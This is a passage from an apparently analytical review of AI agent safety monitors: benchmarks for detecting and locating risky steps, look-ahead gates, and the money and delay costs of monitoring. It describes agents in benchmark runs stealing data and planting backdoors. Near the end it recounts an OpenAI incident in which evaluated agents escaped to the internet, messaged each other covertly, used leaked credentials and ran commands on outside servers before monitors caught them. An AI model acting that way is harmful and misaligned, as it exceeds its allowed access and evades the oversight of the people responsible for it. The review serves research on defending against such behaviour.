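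Models often detected that a run had gone wrong, but they had much more trouble locating the risky steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 88% of the risky synthetic runs and 24% of the safe ones, according to the published scores. For locating risky steps, Strict-F1 counts a prediction as correct if it is within three steps of a risky step and names the right one of twelve kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among models, 37.9 out of 100, while people who had trained with the annotators scored 73.2. Ignoring the kind of failure raised Opus's score to 58.7, which is still modest because a margin of three steps either way covers up to seven steps of a 24-step run.

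This benchmark also compares the same models on the same runs with different amounts of thinking. The first column is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, and the second is Strict-F1 for the risky steps.

| Model | Detecting risky runs | Locating risky steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no thinking | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, most thinking | 75.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 78.6 | 36.8 |
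| Claude Sonnet 4.6, most thinking | 78.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.5, least thinking | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5, most thinking | 68.8 | 34.2 |

Some intermediate settings did slightly better, and Sonnet scored 80.3 on detection with a medium thinking budget. But more thinking did not consistently improve results, even on long runs where a monitor has to connect distant steps. With 536 runs, differences of two or three points could be chance, and the researchers did not match false-positive rates. Still, if monitors needed long reasoning to follow long runs, more thinking should have clearly improved the results.

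Wang, Hou and colleagues also cut unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with unfinished safe runs. Sonnet then flagged only about 40% of the unsafe runs and 6.5% of the safe ones. It flagged runs less readily in this test, which explains part of the fall from 88%. Complete runs also often contain further risky steps and the consequences of the first one. Still, Sonnet missed more than half of the shortened unsafe runs even though they already included a risky action, and recognising the danger before that action would presumably be harder.

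### When an early alarm counts as correct

An alarm that comes before any harmful step could be foresight or a lucky false alarm, and researchers disagree about how to score it. Suppose a monitor stops the agent in the price-list example as it moves the file into the workspace folder. *PreAct-Bench* would count this as correct if the agent was going to leak the file, and so would Lin and colleagues. Sun and colleagues would accept it only if the move already gave an observable sign of risk.

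Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, give no credit for it at all. Their benchmark contains 9,429 synthetic runs of coding agents, some of which go "rogue" by, for example, stealing data or installing a hidden way back into the system. If $s_r$ is the first rogue step and $s_d$ the step at which the monitor raises its first alarm, the early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs with

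$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k$$

where $k$ is normally 3. An alarm before $s_r$ counts as premature, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

A monitor can have high recall and still do badly under this strict rule. One with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs in a held-out test, but only 23% of its detections came within the window, about as many as random timing would give. On average, its first alarm came five steps too early. It also flagged 78% of the clean runs. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge each step in context, flagged 95% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, and 89% of its detections came within the window.

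The rule also has a drawback, since it would count a monitor that can really predict harm as a failure. Whether an early alarm should count as a success depends on the evidence behind it. The probe in *Agent Safety From Within* picked up an early signal from the user's request, but that signal also appears in runs where the agent goes on to refuse, so a monitor that acted on it would stop an agent that was about to refuse.

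Felicia and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improves timing. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to explain itself before each verdict raised recall from 62% to 64%, lowered the false-positive rate from 36.4% to 35.4% and raised the early intervention rate from 0.59 to 0.61. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and each verdict took 2.8 times as long. In the held-out test, the reasoning model o4-mini flagged one of the 108 clean runs, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged six, but o4-mini missed more rogue runs. Both models caught about 85% of all rogue runs in time. Because these are two different models, reasoning may not explain the differences in their results.

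How the researchers had written the test runs mattered far more than the two-point difference between prompts. GPT-4.1-mini had 95% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate on 216 held-out runs. On the larger set used for the reasoning comparison, the same monitor had 62% recall and a 36% false-positive rate. Felicia and colleagues attribute the gap to the templates used for the two sets.

Seeing earlier steps helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly. On the larger set, its recall was 58% when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the previous five, and 60% when it saw the whole run. Most of the violations it caught must therefore have been recognisable from a single step. *StepShield* mainly tests how promptly a monitor recognises a harmful action, and is weaker evidence of how well a monitor catches plans whose steps all look harmless.

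Training a monitor to find the turning point can help a good deal. In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on prefixes of agent runs to stop the agent at the first prefix from which it should not continue. The guard found exactly that point in 90.6% of cases from sources it had not trained on, compared with 58.0% for Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, and 60.4% for TS-Guard, which judges agents' steps. A group of language models had set the labels, so the trained guard had the advantage of learning where those models place the turning point. Each prefix includes the agent's latest action and its result, so a correct alarm can come after the first harmful action has run.

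Particular words trigger some early alarms. In *PASTABench*, Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones. This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early alarms to the right time, but only 27 of QwQ-32B's, though both models had interrupted early in more than 60% of the 1,139 runs. Sun and colleagues conclude that Gemini follows how a situation develops, while open models such as QwQ depend on alarming words. The results could also mean the opposite, because a model that depended heavily on those words should change most when they are replaced. Even for Gemini, only about one early alarm in six moved to the right time, so the replaced words don't explain most of them.

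The same benchmark does not clearly show whether reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length, were no better than ordinary models at naming the risk. But Gemini 3 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, did best of the 16 models, stopping the agent in time and naming the specific risk in 67% of runs.

### The test that would settle it

To find out whether reasoning helps, researchers would have to give one model the same agent transcripts twice, asking once for an immediate verdict and once for a verdict after reasoning. The weights and the rest of the instructions must stay the same. Because a single analysis tends to push the model's score towards 0 or 1, the reasoning mode should also be tested with its score averaged over several analyses.

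The researchers would then use harmless runs they had set aside to choose a separate threshold for each mode, so that both flag, say, 1% of those runs. Even with 1,000 harmless runs, a 1% rate means only ten false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To reliably distinguish a recall of 50% from 60%, they would also need roughly 400 harmful runs, or somewhat fewer because both modes read the same ones.

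A test of whether reasoning monitors can detect harmful plans in advance should use long, real agent runs made up of ordinary tool calls, not written plans. The harmful and harmless runs should come from the same tasks. The monitor should be tested at three points in each harmful run: a few steps before the first harmful action, just before the agent proposes that action, and after the agent proposes it but before it is carried out. If reasoning helps only at the third point, that would be a good reason to use it for blocking actions, but it would not support the claim that reasoning monitors detect harmful plans in advance.

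Harmful runs are the hardest part to obtain, as Anthropic's small set of real overeager actions suggests.

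## Whether predictions of an agent's future can be trusted

A look-ahead monitor makes an agent safer only if its forecasts are right and they change what the agent does. Most evaluations measure only the end result, so they can't show which condition failed, or whether a monitor that reduced harm did so by foreseeing it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a November 2026 study by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, examines each stage separately. The team varied how much power the forecasts had over the agent, measured how often the forecasts were right, and then replaced parts of them with nonsense.

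### Optional advice and a compulsory gate

Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent works without a predictor. In the second, it can ask a predictor about a proposed action and may ignore the answer. In the third, a compulsory gate returns risky actions for revision. The same model usually served as both agent and predictor. Following SafePred, the predictor judged consequences in a single direct step.

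They used two environments. The one for digital work was the benchmark from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in areas such as finance and healthcare, and each comes with tools and records that the agent must not use. The safety score starts at 100 and drops whenever the agent uses a forbidden tool, opens a forbidden record or passes on information it should not. The completion score gives partial credit.

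| Agent | Safety: no predictor | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no predictor | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

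The gate raised all four agents' safety scores, a better result than the study's title suggests. But GLM and GPT also completed noticeably less of their work. Optional advice lowered safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it for the other two.

Some of these differences may be chance. The team repeated the Qwen experiment with Gemini and DeepSeek models as predictors, running a new baseline each time. The three baselines ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, and the change of predictor can't explain that spread because the baselines didn't use one. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score with all three predictors, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, so that effect is probably real. The gate raised the score with all three, by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts but only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other predictors.

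The second environment was *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 household tasks in a physics simulator. It checks safety during the task as well as at the end. For example, a robot fails if it puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, even though the final scene looks fine. The gate lowered the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe, slightly for Qwen (23.0% to 22.4%) and GPT (27.5% to 26.0%) and more for GLM (28.3% to 21.2%).

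Gemini's share of scored runs that were safe successes rose from 20.4% without a predictor to 33.0% with the gate. But the published percentages fit 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without a predictor and 31 in 94 with the gate, so the number of safe successes did not rise. The comparison is fair only if the missing runs were similar to the scored ones.

This test is also noisy. When advice was optional, GPT never consulted the predictor on the household tasks, yet its share of safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Forecasts could not have caused that drop, so differences of about five points in this environment are weak evidence that the predictor helps or hurts.

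The gate also raised the agents' average use per task from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000 on the digital tasks (6.3 times the baseline) and from 45,000 to 141,000 on the household tasks (3.2 times).

### Why advice does so little

On the digital tasks, the predictor's advice usually changed what agents proposed next but mostly did not make them safer. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. Their next proposed action differed from the one they had asked about in 88% to 95% of recorded cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%, depending on the agent.

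Agents may treat a forecast of no risk as permission. In one run, an agent had drafted a compliance report and asked the predictor about filing it. The predictor found no violations and gave a risk of zero. The agent cited that score and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In another run, the agent had already verified the claims it wanted to publish, so the zero-risk forecast only confirmed a sound decision.

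Better forecasts might not fix this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents forecasts that could not be wrong. Their "world model" for interactive tasks was an exact copy of the environment, where the agent could try an action before taking it for real. They tested nine models on four kinds of task, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets.

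Average success fell by up to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models when they had access to the copy. It rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and did not change for the smallest Qwen model. Performance fell further when the researchers made agents simulate every action before taking it. Agents often repeated simulations without making progress. Runs with more simulations tended to end worse, though hard tasks may cause both the extra simulations and the worse results.

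How often a model ran simulations also had little to do with how much they helped. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in 99.6% of interactive runs and had the largest drop in success, while GPT-5 used it in 21%. On a separate set of visual questions, where the world model was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it and several other models used it in under 1% of cases.

These models are now old, and the study measured task success, not safety. The study is also more relevant to optional advice than to a gate, since a gate doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to look ahead. But it makes the later study's poor results with advice less surprising.

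### How often the forecasts are right

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs, each with the action the agent proposed next. The models had to predict whether the action at a given position would be risky. The proposed action is position 1, and the positions run up to 6 on the digital tasks and 3 on the household tasks. From position 2 onwards, a model has to guess both what the agent will do and whether it will be harmful.

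Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can be misleading when few actions are risky. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky. A predictor that flags 10 of the risky actions and 10 of the safe ones is right in 950 cases, so its accuracy is 95%. But its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is only 20%, and a predictor that never flags anything would have the same accuracy. Another predictor that flags 40 risky actions and 90 safe ones has a lower accuracy of 90%, but it catches four times as many risky actions as the first.

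The team therefore also measured recall, precision and whether the predictor named a rule that the agent broke. The last measure matters because an agent can't repair an action properly if the warning concerns the wrong rule. Suppose the first predictor names a correct rule in 6 of its 10 correct warnings. Dividing those 6 by the 60 cases that were either risky or flagged gives a score of 10%.

Several models had much lower recall beyond position 1, even where their accuracy stayed fairly steady. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, recall was below its position 1 level at every later position, whichever rules the model received and whether it predicted directly or step by step. The decline was not universal, and some models' recall recovered at later positions on the household tasks. Where recall did decline, it affected the predictions that distinguish look-ahead monitors from ordinary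 prefix monitors, which already judge the proposed action at position 1.

Part of this decline comes from how the test counts errors. In the price-list example, a predictor might expect the agent to share the file in its next action, but the agent renames the file first and shares it one action later. The test would count a false alarm at position 2 and a miss at position 3, although holding the file at the gate would have been correct. The agent's future is also partly undetermined when the predictor makes its forecast, as the experiments with planted instructions showed. A single recorded continuation can't distinguish a bad forecast from a reasonable one that happened not to come true.

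Predicting step by step did not solve the problem. At position 6, with the full rules available, Qwen's step-by-step forecasts were more accurate than its direct ones but had lower recall. This somewhat supports Chen and colleagues' decision to avoid long simulations in SafePred.

Predicting what even a single action will do can be difficult. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 cases in which the model reads an agent's history and predicts the environment's response to the next action. The correct answers came from executing the actions. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 49.6%. On average, models succeeded in 43.5% of cases where the action changed nothing, but in only 5.1% of cases where it changed something beyond what it named. *EnvSimBench* (2026) likewise found that seven frontier models did much worse when an action changed the environment's state.

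Advocates of look-ahead most want to catch unnamed side effects, such as a Python upgrade that breaks the package manager. But the 5.1% figure overstates how hard this is for a monitor. Almost all the cases behind that figure are long synthetic audits in which one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong, while a monitor needs to predict only that the package manager will break. The average also counts refusals by four Claude models as failures.

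One of the simpler failures is closer to what a monitor faces. In a crafting game, a model predicted that the agent would succeed in making another item, but the agent had already used up its quota. The rule setting the quota had appeared eleven turns earlier, and the prediction was plausible only if one ignored the earlier turns.

### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

If an agent is safer because of its monitor's forecasts, corrupting those forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues kept the gate and altered the predictor's output in several ways. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains folders and documents. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. They also replaced the forecast with the result of trying the action in a sandbox.

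These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks. The last column is safety times completion, divided by 100. This simplifies the overall score that Liu and colleagues designed for their benchmark. Under both scores, a safe agent does poorly if it completes few tasks.

| Condition | Safety | Completion | Safety × completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.81 | 83.63 | 64 |
| Gate with real forecasts | 85.10 | 82.41 | 70 |
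| Gate with irrelevant explanations | 88.56 | 71.92 | 64 |
| Gate with reversed forecasts | 90.13 | 13.67 | 12 |
| Gate with sandbox results | 84.71 | 78.30 | 66 |

Irrelevant explanations raised safety by 3.46 points over real ones and lowered completion by 10.49 points. The forecasts may still have contributed to safety, because the researchers replaced the explanation and removed the numerical score and suggested actions, but the gate still used the predictor's real verdict on each action. An agent that receives an unexplained refusal doesn't know what to fix, so it may give up on part of the task and have fewer chances to break a rule. For Qwen, then, the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its work.

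The reversed forecasts are the stronger evidence about the safety score. They made the gate wrong by design, yet safety rose to 90.1, the highest in the table, while completion fell to 13.7. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, so a reversed gate stops most of its work, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini, safety was a perfect 100 and completion was 4.7.

This safety score can therefore rise because the gate obstructs the agent as well as because its predictions are accurate. Obstruction could explain much of GLM's 10.1-point safety gain with the normal gate, because its completion fell by 8.4 points. It is a less convincing explanation for Qwen, which gained 8.3 points in safety and lost only 1.2 in completion. With the normal gate, the product of safety and completion rose slightly for all four agents, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Measuring the effect of obstruction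 directly would require a gate that blocks equally often but at random, which the study does not include.

The explanations also mattered more for some agents than for others. When they were missing or useless, GLM, like Qwen, had higher safety and lower completion scores. Both scores fell for Gemini, so it seems to have used the content of the explanations to choose safer actions.

### Trying the action instead of predicting it

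The sandbox condition checks the real outcome of each proposed action against the safety rules, which removes errors in predicting what the action will do. For Qwen and GLM, safety was slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts. Forecast errors had evidently lowered Gemini's scores, since its safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the remaining violations as evidence that agents do not use verified information in later decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but a compulsory gate that tests every action against every rule and blocks those that fail should prevent nearly all violations, whether or not the agent uses that information. The remaining violations suggest that the gate did not test some actions or that the sandbox did not check all the rules used in scoring. The sandbox also tests only one action, so it can't detect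 harm that depends on what the agent does later.

A gate can block a dangerous action and then allow it when the agent tries again, as happened in one household run. The agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised the agent to switch off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor again identified the danger but put the risk at 0.45, partly because pouring was the purpose of the task. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

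### What trained predictors might change

The live experiments used only general-purpose models with a prompt and tested only one way of predicting, which limits the case against look-ahead. A model trained on recordings of what followed each action might forecast better. The offline tests included one such model, from the Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Its recall stayed comparatively stable at later positions when it predicted directly, but the researchers did not connect it to a gate.

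Training can make forecasts much more accurate in a familiar environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict the next state in five text environments. In a household game, both models predicted the next state exactly more than 99% of the time, while the best prompted model, given three examples, reached 77%. On a benchmark of varied tool calls, the trained models were exactly right about 49% of the time, and the prompted models never were.

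Errors did not always build up over long simulations either. The researchers let agents complete tasks in environments simulated by the trained Qwen model, then replayed their actions in the real environments. In three structured environments, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as the agents' ordinary attempts. In an online shop, where searches can return almost anything, the relative success rate was only 67%. Starting one agent's simulation from real search results removed nearly all of that agent's shortfall.

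They also used the trained model as something close to a gate. Before an agent in the shop made its final purchase, which it could not undo, the model predicted whether the purchase would satisfy the request, and the agent went ahead only if the prediction was favourable. With at most two checks per run, the success rates of all seven agents rose by between 1.0 and 15.6 percentage points. Allowing more checks could lower the success rate, which for GPT-4-turbo was 33% with up to two checks per run and 26% with up to fifty. The experiment shows that forecasts can prevent some failures to buy the right product, but it did not test whether they can prevent harm.

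The predictor had trained on 70,000 runs in that same shop, and training may help much less in an unfamiliar environment. Qwen-AgentWorld, the better of the two specialised world models in *GlobeBench*, came 15th out of 20, and the other came 19th. Saban and colleagues did not test the model Qwen-AgentWorld was built from, so Qwen-AgentWorld could still have improved on a weak starting point.

The trained monitor of Xiong and colleagues provides more direct evidence about safety. When it gave its verdict without first writing a forecast, the average attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 68% to 56%. Obstruction can't explain this result, because the forecasts improved both measures. The comparison may exaggerate the forecasts' value, though, since the monitor was trained to judge with a forecast. Obstruction did appear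 in a version trained with more emphasis on forecasts that help the verdict. It let 3.4% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 46% of harmless tasks.

The November study included neither this monitor nor the recurrent one that Lin and colleagues trained, so its results don't show that trained look-ahead fails. They are still good evidence against assuming that a prompted forecast makes an agent safer.

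### Telling foresight from obstruction

A decisive experiment would run one agent on the same tasks several times, with gates that differ only in the source of their verdicts:

- a prefix monitor that judges the proposed action without a forecast;
- the same model with a written forecast;
- a predictor trained on recorded runs from similar environments;
- the outcomes of running the agent several steps ahead in a sandbox;
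- real verdicts shuffled among unrelated actions.

The researchers would set each gate to block the same share of harmless actions and count the tasks the agent completed without a violation. If forecasts did no better than shuffled verdicts, the safety gain would come merely from obstructing the agent. If they beat the shuffled verdicts but not the prefix monitor, the benefit would come from judging the present action well. The gap between the trained predictor and the sandbox would show how much improving the forecasts could still help.

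The tasks would need to include delayed harm. They would also need to include harmful and harmless runs that begin alike, as in a test of reasoning monitors. Running each of the 210 digital tasks once would probably not provide enough data to distinguish a 60% rate of safe completion from a 70% rate.

The experiment should also test forecasts by the decisions they lead to. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a world model is good enough if the agent makes the same decision with it as in the real environment, even if the predicted text differs. Similarly, a monitor's forecast would pass if the gate reached the same verdict from it as from what really happens next. A forecast that gets the name of the shared folder wrong would pass if it correctly predicted that strangers could open the price list.

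## What monitoring costs in money and delay

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a compulsory gate raised the agents' token use about sixfold on digital tasks. A developer who can't afford that on every run has to monitor fewer runs or use a cheaper monitor. The cost comes from reading the transcript, writing an analysis and simulating what the agent might do next, and some of these steps cost much more than others.

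### Reading, writing and simulating

A language model processes a prompt quickly because it can handle all the tokens in parallel. It generates text more slowly because each new token depends on the one before it and so needs a separate forward pass.

Ferrao and Kumar measured the difference on 96 agent trajectories that averaged 12,430 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took 55 seconds to read and score all of them. When it wrote an analysis before each score, it took 533 seconds. The analyses averaged 457 tokens, which added less than 4% to the text, but they made the checks almost ten times slower. These figures imply that the model took about 0.05 milliseconds to read a token and about 11 milliseconds to write one.

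If a monitor simulates the agent by running it forward four times, and each continuation takes 1,000 tokens, the agent writes 4,000 tokens, nearly nine times as many as in one of those analyses. The four continuations can run in parallel, so the delay may be no longer than for one, but the developer pays for all four. A forecast that predicts one step after another can't save time this way, because each predicted step depends on the one before it.

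### Why re-reading adds up

A blocking monitor has to run before every action, and the transcript is longer each time. Suppose each action adds $n$ tokens to the transcript and the agent takes $T$ actions. At check $t$ the monitor reads $nt$ tokens, so over the whole run it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} nt = \frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after each action, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. With 200 actions of 500 tokens each, the final transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the monitor reads about 10 million in total. With 400 actions, it reads about 40 million.

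Prefix caching avoids most of this repeated processing. In most language models, the internal state for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end leaves the earlier states unchanged. The server can store these states and process only the new tokens at each check. In the example, the monitor would process each of the 100,000 tokens once. The model still has to relate new tokens to the stored ones, so checks get somewhat slower as the transcript grows.

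Ferrao and Kumar tested caching by having Gleipnir check every tool call in the 96 trajectories, which took 1,882 checks. The costs below are for 1,000 trajectories on a GPU rented by the hour.

| Checks | Gleipnir 27B: time | Gleipnir 27B: cost | Gleipnir 4B: time | Gleipnir 4B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per trajectory | 23.4 s | $0.54 | 5.8 s | $0.13 |
| Every tool call, no caching | 285.7 s | $6.61 | 74.1 s | $1.71 |
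| Every tool call, with caching | 77.3 s | $1.79 | 39.9 s | $0.92 |

Caching made the larger monitor 3.7 times faster and the smaller one 1.9 times faster. Each request also takes a fixed amount of time that caching doesn't reduce, and this is a larger share of the smaller monitor's total. Caching saves more time in longer sessions. In a synthetic session of about a million tokens and 598 checks, the smaller monitor took 595 seconds with caching and would have taken an estimated 7,665 seconds without it.

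The server has to keep the stored states of every active session in GPU memory, and Ferrao and Kumar did not test how well this works with many agents at once. Caching also fails for models in which earlier tokens depend on later ones, such as Perplexity's pplx-decider, a general-purpose classifier built on the same base model as Gleipnir 27B. At its list price, pplx-decider costs about $0.25 per 1,000 trajectories with one check each, less than half Gleipnir's cost. If it checks every tool call so that it can block actions, it costs about $3.00, more than Gleipnir's $1.79.

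DreamGuard's fixed-length hidden state avoids the growing cache, but the monitor can't go back to a detail that the state has lost.

Caching saves a reasoning monitor much less. Let $r$ be the time to read a token, $w$ the time to write one, and $m$ the length of the analysis. With caching, the total time for a run is roughly

$$rnT + wmT$$

Caching reduces only the time the monitor takes to read. At the speeds measured above, for a run of 20 actions and 12,400 tokens, it would cut reading time from 6 seconds to 0.6. The monitor would still spend about 100 seconds writing, so its total time would fall by about 5%.

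### What is in the 229-fold price gap

On the six benchmarks where Gleipnir 27B tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a thousand evaluations cost $0.41 with Gleipnir and $94.79 with Opus, which wrote an analysis each time. Ferrao and Kumar base their claim that Gleipnir is 229 times cheaper on these costs.

The unmodified Qwen model that Gleipnir 27B started from costs $1.85 per thousand evaluations through a commercial provider when it answers with a single token. That is already 51 times cheaper than Opus, because the model is smaller, belongs to a cheaper class of product and writes no analysis. The remaining factor of 4.5 in the price gap between Gleipnir and Opus comes from running the model on a rented GPU with faster software instead of paying a provider's price. Training improved accuracy but, as Ferrao and Kumar acknowledge, contributed nothing to the saving.

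The rented GPU costs $7.99 an hour, and the price of $0.41 per 1,000 evaluations assumes that it is always busy, performing about 19,300 evaluations an hour. Gleipnir would still be cheaper than Opus at anything above 84 evaluations an hour, even if the GPU were idle most of the time. To be cheaper than the Qwen model from a commercial provider, Gleipnir would need to perform about 4,300 an hour, or 22% of the GPU's capacity. A company that runs only a few agents might spend less by paying per token.

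The Opus price leaves out discounts for cached text and for work that can wait. These discounts could matter to a company that checks every action. Cached input costs between a twentieth and a tenth of the normal price for four OpenAI models that Ferrao and Kumar used.

Developers can also make written analysis cheaper by accepting more delay, because a GPU can write the next token of many analyses at once. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model handled 64 transcripts together, its cost per transcript fell by a factor of 6.7, but the median wait rose from 5 seconds to 59. That wait is acceptable for a review after the session but too long for a monitor that holds up each action. Gleipnir benefits much less from batching because a single transcript already keeps the GPU busy. Its larger version processed only 5% more text per second with eight requests at once than with one.

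### Delay per check

Lin and colleagues timed seven monitors on the same four benchmarks, from when each monitor received an action to when it made a decision. The last column gives the delay each monitor would add to a session of 200 actions, calculated by multiplying their results by 200.

| Monitor | Time per check | Added over 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.016–0.034 s | 3–7 s |
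| TRACES | 0.066–0.106 s | 13–21 s |
| PolicyGuard | 0.063–0.128 s | 13–26 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.130–0.446 s | 26–89 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 0.8–1.2 s | 3–4 min |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 s | 18–23 min |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 s | 24–65 min |

DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per check, so 200 checks take 5 seconds. SafePred needed 7.7 seconds per check on SafetyDrift, and at that speed 200 checks take about 26 minutes. If the agent itself needs 10 seconds per action and the monitor checks every action, SafePred would lengthen a 200-action session from 33 minutes to 59. The user would probably not notice the delay from DreamGuard.

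The three slowest monitors all write text or code before they decide. DreamGuard shows that looking ahead doesn't have to be slow if the monitor doesn't write out its prediction. The times for GuardAgent and SafePred depend on the language model behind them, and a faster model could narrow the gap.

DreamGuard's speed advantage over other fast monitors matters less. With caching, Gleipnir 27B took 41 milliseconds per check, which would add about 8 seconds over 200 actions. It ran on a newer GPU and on different trajectories, so its time is not strictly comparable with DreamGuard's, but the difference is only a few seconds per session, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

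A fast classifier can also become slow if the transcript is long and the server has no cached copy of it. Gleipnir 27B took 0.2 seconds for a typical trajectory but 10.8 seconds for a prompt of 262,144 tokens, which is longer than SafePred usually takes.

### How cost limits coverage

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds "roughly 20%" to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computation the company's models use to produce output. At that rate, a company with 1,000 GPUs running agents would need about 200 more for the monitors. The share varies widely between workloads, and a spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It may therefore be a poor guide to the overhead of monitoring a public product.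 The estimate already includes the savings from staged monitoring, in which the monitors that use more compute examine only what lighter ones pass on.

A developer with a limited budget can run a good monitor on some of its agents' work or a cheaper, weaker one on all of it. A monitor with recall $R$ that checks a random share $q$ of runs catches a share $qR$ of the harmful ones. With 90% recall, a monitor that checks a tenth of all runs catches 9% of the harmful ones, while a monitor with 60% recall that checks every run catches 60%.

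Sampling works much better for discovering a habit than for stopping a particular act. If agents misbehave in the same way in 20 separate runs, the chance that the sampled monitor catches at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - qR)^{20} = 1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 85\%$$

provided that its errors are independent. The developer could then fix the cause, but most of the 20 harmful runs would have gone unnoticed at the time.

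Developers usually monitor the work where they expect trouble rather than a random sample, and the Hugging Face incident shows how that can fail. During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the agents reached the internet through a service for installing software packages, which they also used to leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers by the next day. OpenAI's security systems raised an alert only on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

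OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The estimate that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning comes from OpenAI's later tests of its current system. The company also ran its auto-review system, which can block actions, on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

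The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour. People would also have had to respond suitably to an alert. One internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

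OpenAI explains that it left the monitors off because it had concentrated monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous, which were internal deployments and advanced training runs. It does not say that it did this to save money. Cost may have been one reason to set priorities at all, but OpenAI's account supports only the conclusion that it misjudged where the danger was. Cheap monitoring would make such misjudgements less harmful, because the developer would have less need to choose which workloads to monitor. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools.

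*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about a developer's monitors that independent evaluators should test from inside the company. The first claim, about coverage, is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.

### When a late answer is good enough

A monitor's own speed can matter little when people decide how to respond, as in OpenAI's procedure for its research systems. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Because the whole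 process can take an hour, a monitor that takes 8 seconds instead of 25 milliseconds makes no practical difference. The monitor's speed would matter more if OpenAI shut down severe cases automatically, which it wants to do in the long run.

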